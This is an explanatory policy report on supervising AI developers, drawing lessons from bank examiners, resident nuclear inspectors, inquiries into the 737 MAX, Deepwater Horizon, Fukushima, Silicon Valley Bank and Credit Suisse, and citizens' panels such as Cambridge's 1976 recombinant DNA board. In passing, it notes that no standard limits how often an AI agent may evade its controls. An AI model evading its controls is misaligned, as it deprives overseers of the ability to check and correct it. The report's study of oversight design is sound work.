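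Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market swings. They then give it an overall rating on the same scale. The Federal Reserve uses a different scale for the largest holding companies. A bank's directors and senior managers learn the rating but may not disclose it. A poor rating can block acquisitions and raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums.

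When examiners find a weakness, they usually begin by privately telling the board what to fix, in a warning called a "matter requiring attention". If that fails, the regulator can seek a private written commitment and then issue a formal order, which it normally has to publish. It can restrict the bank's business, remove executives and, for the worst knowing violations, impose fines of more than $2 million a day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can also close a failing bank. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting the private warnings mainly to breaches of law and practices that could do a bank material financial harm.

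Keeping bank ratings secret makes bankers more willing to speak frankly and prevents panic. If depositors learned that their bank had a poor rating, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners feared. AI developers have no depositors, so this second reason hardly applies to them. An AI inspector would need to keep security flaws and trade secrets confidential, but the case for hiding an overall grade is much weaker. Secrecy also removes the deterrent effect of publicity and makes it hard for outsiders to notice a lenient examiner.

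Banks fund the OCC through compulsory assessments based mainly on their size, and the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Neither a bank nor a plant owner can withhold payment over a finding it dislikes. However, a national bank can convert to a state charter and pay its fees to a state regulator instead, which gives the OCC a reason to keep banks happy. A government could avoid this problem by giving AI developers only one possible supervisor.

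### Does the inspector need a desk in the building?

Supervisors can have the wide access and discretion that Wills wants for them without an office inside the company. The OCC stations examiners at large banks, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. A nuclear inspector has to be at the plant to notice a leaking valve, but a bank examiner can read most of the evidence anywhere, and a supervisor could probably do the same with an AI developer's logs and test results. Tests that need a model's weights are an exception, because keeping a copy in a government office would give thieves a second target.

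An inspector's standing access to information matters more than having a desk at the company. A company that knows exactly which figures it must report can improve them without becoming safer, but it is harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask for anything. Continuous attention also matters, because the most worrying events at an AI developer may happen between releases. Bank supervisors monitor lightly all year and examine particular subjects in more depth, and each bank keeps the same team of supervisors.

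Wills would apply this to AI by banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports, ask for more when something concerned them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills concedes that companies may find it hard to know what such a supervisor wants, and that officials may act arbitrarily or block useful products.

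Supervisors also rely on the firm to organise its information for them, since even 20 people cannot read everything a large bank produces, and managers can still talk privately without leaving a record. A team that studies one firm closely may miss a danger that several firms share. Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors have put more effort into examining the same issue at many banks at once, and AI supervisors would need to do this from the start.

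Placing inspectors on site still has some value, because an engineer is more likely to mention an odd log entry to someone down the corridor than to write to a federal agency. But the NRC is keeping two residents at each site while cutting engineering inspections by nearly four-fifths, so a law that only required AI companies to host resident officials would not guarantee much scrutiny.

### Public or private, and how many people

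*Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues from a 2024 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, compares nine auditing regimes but does not cover resident nuclear inspectors or bank examiners. It looks mainly at critical American industries with fast innovation, measured by patents, and examines a typical product or security system in each. The cases are aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, online platforms in the European Union, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

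Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could hurt many people, risks were uncertain, checks were costly, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, most security audits and standard benchmarks.

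The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the arrangement works. To make a recommendation, Stein and colleagues assume that an arrangement works well when it suits the conditions of its industry. Some of their measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. The division of labour they propose is sensible, but the argument about sensitive information supports it better than the nine cases do.

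One estimate is that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff. This estimate, offered as a rough first approximation, comes from scaling other regulators' staff to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at more than three times that, so the same method would now give a much larger number. Scaling by the number of firms seems more useful. The Federal Reserve's teams had between 120 and 160 people in total for eight companies, and the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors. A team of 20 at each of five AI developers would need 100 people, plus the specialists they would call on, which also suggests a total in the low hundreds.

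### The six questions answered

| Question | NRC residents | Examiners of large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The NRC | The OCC or the Federal Reserve |
| Who pays? | Mostly the companies the NRC licenses, through fees | Banks, through compulsory assessments |
| What may they see? | The plant and its records, with an employee's access | All the bank's affairs, including internal reports |
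| What may the agency publish? | Reports and grades, except on security matters | Formal orders, but not ratings or private warnings |
| What may the agency order? | Repairs, a shutdown or loss of the licence | Changes to the business, fines, removal of executives or closure |
| When does somebody review the inspectorate? | Yearly self-assessments, with a wider review planned for December 2028 | No fixed date for the whole system, but inspectors general review costly failures |

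### What an AI inspector would lack

A law could give an AI inspector all of this access, but the inspector would have far fewer standards to measure a developer against. Nuclear inspectors work with detailed engineering codes and numerical limits. A reactor with more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation loses its Green rating on that measure. A large bank must have common equity, roughly its shareholders' own money, worth at least 4.5% of its risk-adjusted assets, plus further buffers. There is no comparable limit on how often an AI agent may evade its controls, or on how good a model may be at hacking before its developer must keep it private, and developers choose their own thresholds.

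The nuclear and bank regulators can also take away a firm's permission to operate. A reactor needs an NRC licence and a bank needs a charter, whereas an American developer needs no licence to train or sell a frontier model. Congress could require one in a single act, but researchers will probably need years to develop agreed measurements of AI risk. In the meantime, an inspector could look into questions with clearer answers, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept complete logs and followed up strange results. Bank examiners already make similar judgements, also without a formula, when they rate a bank's management.

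## What official inquiries found when oversight bodies failed

Regulators with detailed standards and the power to close a firm have still missed disasters, or foreseen them and done too little. After the worst failures, official investigators read the emails and interview the people involved, which economists running experiments can rarely do. Inquiries into five such failures, in aviation, oil drilling, nuclear power and banking, reconstructed what each overseer knew and how it responded.

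### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

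People at Boeing had seen this danger years earlier, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that later brought down both planes, but did not tell the FAA either. The rules did not require representatives to report all of this.

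The FAA also made decisions based on outdated information. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a challenge to a decision should come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. Boeing's representatives did not have that independence, and neither would a developer's safety team if a government let it certify the developer's models.

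The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash despite knowing the risk. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency could have grounded the plane, but it relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

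The committee blamed Boeing's concealment, excessive delegation and "regulatory capture", citing cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The charge of capture is debatable, but the narrower findings rest on emails and test records that are hard to dismiss.

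In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now approves each representative individually, and companies must disclose more about safety-critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board named the FAA's weak surveillance as a contributing cause, since the agency had failed to make Boeing fix repeated lapses of the same kind. The 2020 law had focused on how the FAA approves designs, but this failure happened in manufacturing. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new planes, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors, which at least lets the agency compare what the two groups find.

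### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety on the rigs. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and releasing more than four million barrels of oil.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, and found that complacency had affected the government too. It attributed much of the weakness of the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to conflicting missions. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," the commission wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

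Studies the agency commissioned in 2002 and 2004 raised doubts about whether blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, could cut through drill pipe at great depth. The agency could have refused BP a permit or demanded proof that the equipment would work. Instead, it approved the well and several later design changes, some of which may have made a blowout more likely. At a 2010 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker complained that officials had put companies on the "honor system" by letting them decide how to comply with a safety requirement.

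The agency was also badly short of inspectors. Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps* reports that about 60 inspectors covered nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, or roughly 65 each. On the Pacific coast, ten inspectors covered 23 facilities. Gulf inspectors had little direction about what to inspect, and their training guide dated from 1984 to 1991. Oil companies also paid much better than the agency did.

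It is not clear how much the conflict of missions mattered. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* puts more weight on a political shift towards oil production in the years before the spill. If he is right, a separate safety agency would have faced much of the same pressure, because the same politicians would have set its budget and chosen its head. Corruption seems to have mattered less than the headlines suggested. MMS staff had broken ethics rules, some by accepting gifts from companies, but the commission's chief counsel, as quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, found no evidence that such lapses contributed to the blowout. Honest inspectors with so many facilities to cover could have missed the same problems.

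*Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010) explains that investigators had identified weaknesses at the agency before the spill and that reform was already under way. The government acted faster after the spill. It planned to move revenue collection to a new office and give leasing and safety to two separate bureaus, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's co-chairs thought the initial split did not go far enough because every division still reported to the same senior official.

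Separation alone did not fix the inspections. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) was still proposing ways to update the bureau's inspections.

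### Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made. Since 2006, Japan's nuclear safety agency and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave no specific order. It had learned of emergency measures that American plants adopted after the attacks of September 2001 but had not passed them on, and the commission thought they might have prevented the accident. Four days before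 the earthquake, TEPCO told the agency it had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible.

The commission called this regulatory capture, citing mostly evidence about careers and expertise. Senior ministry officials could expect jobs at power companies when they retired. Staff at the safety agency changed posts every few years, so few became experts, and they depended on the companies to explain the technology. In the early 1990s, a second safety body considered requiring plants to prepare for a long power cut, but it asked the companies to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary.

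In a preface to the English edition, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed habits of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience". Critics replied that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. They have a point, since FAA managers in Washington also deferred to a company that knew more than they did.

Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, and restricted its staff from moving back to bodies that promote nuclear power. Every reactor had to meet new standards before it could restart. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. It did not have to prove that the reactor was dangerous, because the company had to show that it was safe. The refusal is fairly good evidence that the new regulator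 is willing to block a restart.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its customers had more money in the bank than the government insured.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had been writing to Silicon Valley Bank about its weaknesses for years. In a review of its own conduct, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they did find. They had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. The number of open findings was about three times that at similar banks, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*.

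Federal Reserve supervisors could have taken stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank, and at times they nearly did. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a written agreement requiring it to fix its computer systems, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The bank had no chief risk officer from April 2022. Supervisors decided not to cite it for this because it was looking for one, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*. They rated the bank's governance "satisfactory" from 2017 to 2021, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*.

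In interviews with the Federal Reserve's reviewers, supervisory staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one, although no written policy required leniency. The number of supervisors across the Federal Reserve System fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The Federal Reserve had also raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. As the bank approached the new threshold, supervisors held back, partly because senior officials worried about applying the tougher rules before the bank reached it.

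A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed with part of this account, arguing that supervisors had been assertive enough but about the wrong things. The list of open findings supports him. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, and six concerned liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand. Only one dealt with interest-rate risk, and supervisors opened it less than four months before the collapse. The two explanations are compatible, since a bank with 31 open findings may struggle to see which one could cause it to fail. An AI overseer should probably tell a developer which findings would block a launch if left unresolved.

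Officials in Washington were supposed to catch poor supervision but did not. They rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank for its "superior ability".

The Federal Reserve had received much the same criticism before. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked outsiders to review its supervision, including the work of examiners stationed inside the largest banks. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of their 2009 draft, the reviewers found that supervisors deferred to banks, particularly in profitable periods, and that seeking consensus caused delay. Supervisors had also shifted from examining risks to examining the procedures for managing them. One person told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The New York Federal Reserve never formally completed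 the review, which circulated mostly inside the Federal Reserve.

Two years later the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 smaller banks that had failed and found that in many cases examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late to save the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found similar faults in its own supervision of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, according to JD Supra's *The Federal Reserve and FDIC's Reports*.

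The 2009 and 2010 reviews led to closer supervision of the largest banks, but Silicon Valley Bank was too small to qualify. In late 2025, new leaders at the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on serious financial risks, which addresses the witness's criticism. They also planned to cut the supervisory staff in Washington by about 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's finding that staffing had not kept pace with the banks.

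### Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, supervised Credit Suisse through a series of scandals, including corrupt loans in Mozambique and a loss of about $5.5 billion in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. In March 2023, after customers had withdrawn huge sums, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse.

By its own account, FINMA inspected the bank on site 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It opened repeated enforcement proceedings and ordered changes. It could also bar managers from the industry and, in extreme cases, withdraw the bank's licence, but it could not impose fines. FINMA says it used its powers to their limits and needed stronger ones.

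In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame for Credit Suisse's collapse on the bank's managers. It also found that supervision by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had been only partly effective despite the regulator's many interventions. It criticised FINMA for granting a concession in 2017 that made the bank's capital look stronger than it was. A lack of legal powers cannot excuse that concession, because FINMA chose to grant it.

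FINMA's complaint about its powers still has some merit. Withdrawing the licence of a bank as large as Credit Suisse could have started a worldwide panic, so the bank had little reason to believe that FINMA would do it. Because FINMA couldn't impose fines, it had few penalties between an order the bank could answer with another improvement plan and a licence withdrawal that might have destroyed the bank. Escalating penalties work badly when nobody believes the regulator will use the harshest one and the intermediate ones are missing. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed giving FINMA the power to fine banks, making named managers answerable for particular duties, and requiring UBS to hold much more capital.

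Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They propose that an organisation publish how many of its decisions changed after a challenge, since a low number of stops could mean that all is well or that nobody dares to order one. They would also accept a stop tested under independent observation. For an AI developer, this could be a drill in which the overseer orders a pause in a training run and times how long the company takes to obey. A drill would show that a pause order works, but not that an official would give one when a pause costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

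### Seven ways to fail

| Failure mode | Clearest example | What to ask about an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the subject for information | The FAA and the MCAS redesign | Can it see logs that the developer did not select? |
| Delegated checking | Boeing's authorised representatives | Who pays and promotes the person who signs? |
| Conflicting missions | MMS | Does the same agency promote the industry? |
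| Slow escalation | Silicon Valley Bank | What happens when a finding stays open past its deadline? |
| Unused powers | Japan's nuclear agency | When did it last use or rehearse its strongest power? |
| Thin staffing | MMS | Does its budget grow with the industry? |
| Ritual compliance | Silicon Valley Bank | Which findings changed a model or a decision? |

The term "ritual compliance" draws on *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. A large organisation is too complicated for an outsider to check directly, so auditors check the systems it uses to control itself. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to audit. Everyone can produce the right documents, and the public feels reassured, whether or not the underlying work is good.

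Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the approval of the 737 MAX had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. At Silicon Valley Bank, managers sometimes treated a serious risk as a procedural problem to fix. The yearly review of Anthropic's safety framework covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, so it could easily fail in the same way.

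Power's idea needs some caution, because almost any paperwork looks like a ritual after a disaster. Procedures can also reveal real trouble, as when a bank goes months without a chief risk officer. As a safeguard, the overseer could pick some procedures each year and test whether they work, for instance by planting a fake incident in a developer's logs and seeing whether anyone reports it.

These failures also make one another worse. An agency with too few engineers has to delegate its checks, and after some years of delegating them it may no longer have anyone who can question the results.

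In all five cases, the overseer had important evidence of the danger before the disaster or, for the 737 MAX, before the second crash. Better access might have alerted the FAA to the danger of MCAS sooner, but it would have made little difference to the Japanese agency, which already knew that a tsunami could cut the plant's power. Plans for AI oversight that concentrate on what evaluators may see therefore leave out a large part of the problem, which is who must act on a finding and by when.

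### What inquiries cannot show

Governments open inquiries after disasters, not after a company heeds a warning, so inquiries show how oversight fails but give almost no evidence of how often it succeeds. The FAA had delegated checks to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and the House committee itself called two such crashes extraordinary given that progress. Delegation may have contributed to the crashes, but it was also part of the system that approved many safe aircraft. Banks similar to Silicon Valley Bank also had unresolved findings from examiners, and most of them survived.

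Investigators can spot the decisive warning more easily because they know what happened next, whereas an official with 31 open findings does not know which one will matter.

Inquiries can also be weakened by conflicts of interest, short deadlines and limited powers. The Federal Reserve investigated itself, and American Action Forum points out that the Fed blamed a 2018 loosening of bank rules rather than inflation and its own interest-rate rises. The Deepwater Horizon commission had six months and no power to compel testimony, and it reported while experts were still analysing the blowout preventer.

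Most inquiries disband before anyone can tell whether their recommendations worked. The Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative did return to this question in its *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022). Elsewhere, the evidence on reforms comes mostly from auditors' reports and later accidents, which reveal failures better than successes.

An AI oversight body could make its record less one-sided by logging every question and order it sends to a developer, along with what the developer changed as a result. Researchers could then compare the questions and orders that worked with those that did not, without waiting for a catastrophe.

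## What lay members and citizens' panels have done

The officials in these inquiries often knew about a danger and had grown used to it. Outsiders might be quicker to object, since they have no career in the field to protect and may have to live with the consequences. Britain's medical and legal regulators now give outsiders at least half their seats, though this does not guarantee them influence. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and asked a group of residents to judge whether a new kind of genetic research was safe enough for their city.

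### Asilomar, where scientists wrote their own rules

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another scientist telephoned Berg to object, worried about putting such genes into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. By 1974 many molecular biologists had agreed to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

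Roger Dworkin, one of only four lawyers at the Asilomar meeting, reports in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that the organisers spent nearly all of the first three days on science and put off public policy until the third evening. The participants received a 2,500-word statement at 8:30 on the last morning and had to adopt it by noon. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, stayed away and sent an open letter demanding that the public take part.

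The lawyers did have some influence. Dworkin told the scientists that they might have to pay damages if their work injured someone. Any lawyer would have thought this obvious, but the scientists were shocked. Several drafters of the statement later told him that the legal discussion had strongly affected it. Dworkin objects that experts in biology were making social policy, in which they had no special expertise. He does not accuse the organisers of bad faith, since they had halted their own work and invited both critics and the press.

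The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based the guidelines it issued in June 1976 on the statement. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they could contain an organism, and required weakened bacteria for some experiments.

### The city's moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge for recombinant DNA research. According to Scheffler (2025), *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the university announced a public meeting in a local paper's classified pages without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. But some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a weekly newspaper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings and asked why the work had to happen in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what the laboratories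 would put into the sewers.

Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers to stop threats to public health, so the council did not need the universities' consent. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months. The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members.

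Sullivan explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He appointed residents instead, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

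The board had to decide only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. It could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety committee reports, and it could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval.

### How the residents reached a decision

The members met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides, according to Cambridge Day. None had done biological research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead, under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's.

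On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to put most of the board's proposals into law. Even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, whereas the NIH itself could bind only the researchers it funded. It also added several requirements:

- P3 experiments had to use weakened strains of bacteria.
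- Laboratories had to train all their staff, try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a technician and at least one community member from outside the institution, whom the city's health board approved.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
- Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.
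- Experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with weakened bacteria could not take place in Cambridge at all.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city forbade experiments he wanted to do, even though the NIH allowed them.

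The board thought its advantage was that it did not feel the "empathy factor", its term for concern that universities might lose grants or researchers. The residents did not discover a danger that scientists had missed. Scientists later came to think the technique was much less dangerous than they had feared, so it is hard to tell whether the extra rules prevented any harm. The board's remit may also have been too narrow. George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

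### What happened to the rules

The city's oversight soon lapsed. By the spring of 1979 so many members had left the city committee that it could no longer function, and Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the 1977 rules by mistake. Biogen, a biotechnology company, discovered this in 1980 when it asked to open a laboratory in Cambridge.

Biogen helped to revive the rules. The company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive wrote that in Cambridge the battle had already been fought, while neighbouring cities were still uncertain. Somerville, for example, had no rules, and in 1981 another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site there after about 200 residents turned out for a meeting and the city refused a permit. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted a yearly public review of its permit, because it did not want to invest millions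 of dollars in a site that the city could close at any review. The council agreed to a yearly inspection instead.

Local knowledge was useful in these talks. When the residents' board met again to question Biogen, it emerged that many nearby buildings had old wooden sewer pipes that often leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically modified bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was not dangerous, but Vellucci's question about the sewers had been sensible.

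Politics also affected the oversight. Sullivan picked the residents in 1976 because they had no stake in the research. In 1980 he told the revived city committee that its job was "not to obstruct" the industry. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes but would "roast" him at the public hearing. An official who picks a citizens' panel can pick agreeable citizens, which is a good reason to choose members by lottery.

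### A lay majority on the fertility regulator

Britain has put a technical field under permanent lay control. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work in 1991, licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Under the 1990 law that created it, neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or anyone who has worked with embryos or funded research on them. People from those groups must make up at least a third but less than half of the other members, so experts always have a substantial voice but can't outvote the lay members.

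Parliament decides some moral questions itself instead of leaving them to the authority. It set the best-known limit, which bans keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. When scientists developed a way to avoid some inherited diseases by using part of a donor's egg, the government asked the authority to find out what the public thought, and a separate panel of scientists reviewed whether the technique was safe and effective. Parliament then voted in 2015 to allow it. The process took several years, which was tolerable because clinics could not legally offer the treatment in the meantime.

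### One outsider on a research ethics board

American research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, are a much weaker version of the same idea. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no ties to the institution. The same person can fill both roles, so a board may have only one outsider.

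*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) draws on recordings of 17 review board meetings at large medical research centres. Community members seldom took the lead in reviewing a study and were hesitant to do so. When they had no assigned part in a review, they contributed markedly more than other unassigned members, mostly about what the consent form told patients. They seemed to offer a non-scientist's view of the study rather than to represent the community.

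Silence on these boards extends beyond lay members. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that at eight leading medical centres the chair and the main reviewers did most of the talking, and the other members said little. But lay members have extra reasons to stay quiet. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* cites a survey of 32 lay members, 88% of whom had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, although 72% held advanced degrees. In *Understanding and optimising patient and public involvement in trial oversight*, a study of eight clinical trials, a member of the public recalled being too shy at first to ask what a term meant, and later too embarrassed to ask because the group had been using it for so long.

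Many lay members concentrate on consent forms. Nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* considered this their main duty. This helps because a doctor who knows the terms cannot easily tell which ones will confuse a patient. Klitzman quotes a chair whose board postpones studies with unclear forms and gives extra weight to community members' opinions on whether to postpone. But a clear form does not make a badly designed study safe, and lay members rely heavily on the scientists for the rest of the study, according to *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025).

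The same review of 38 studies suggests a partial remedy. Non-scientists on ethics boards tended to describe themselves by the expertise they lacked, while members of separate community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their communities. Part of the trouble may be that board members are asked only vaguely to represent the public. Klitzman's interviewees often could not say whom their community members represented, and some of these members were lawyers or retired researchers. There is still little evidence on which mix of members makes the best decisions, partly because it is hard to say what the correct decision would have been.

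The Cambridge residents formed their own board, spent about 100 hours on a single question and called the scientists as witnesses, whereas a lone outsider on an ethics board has to interrupt a meeting that scientists are running. The studies do not show which of these differences matters most, but they give little reason to expect much from one lay seat on a technical AI committee.

### Asking the public about AI

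AI companies have consulted the public several times, mostly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries, compared their views with its written rules for its models, and changed some of those rules.

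Deliberative polls give people time to learn before they answer. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed chatbots in small online groups and questioned experts. Majorities accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. In 2024 Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to advise on European AI policy.

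Some of these exercises changed what a model does. But none gave participants a say in whether a developer should train or release a model, and the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. The Cambridge board also only gave advice, but the council had already stopped the riskier experiments and could turn the board's advice into law.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for lay members or citizens' panels. They show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but not which model an overseer should delay or what risk people would accept in return for a better medicine. Unease also does not mean that people want to do the checking themselves. In a 2025 Gallup survey, more Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

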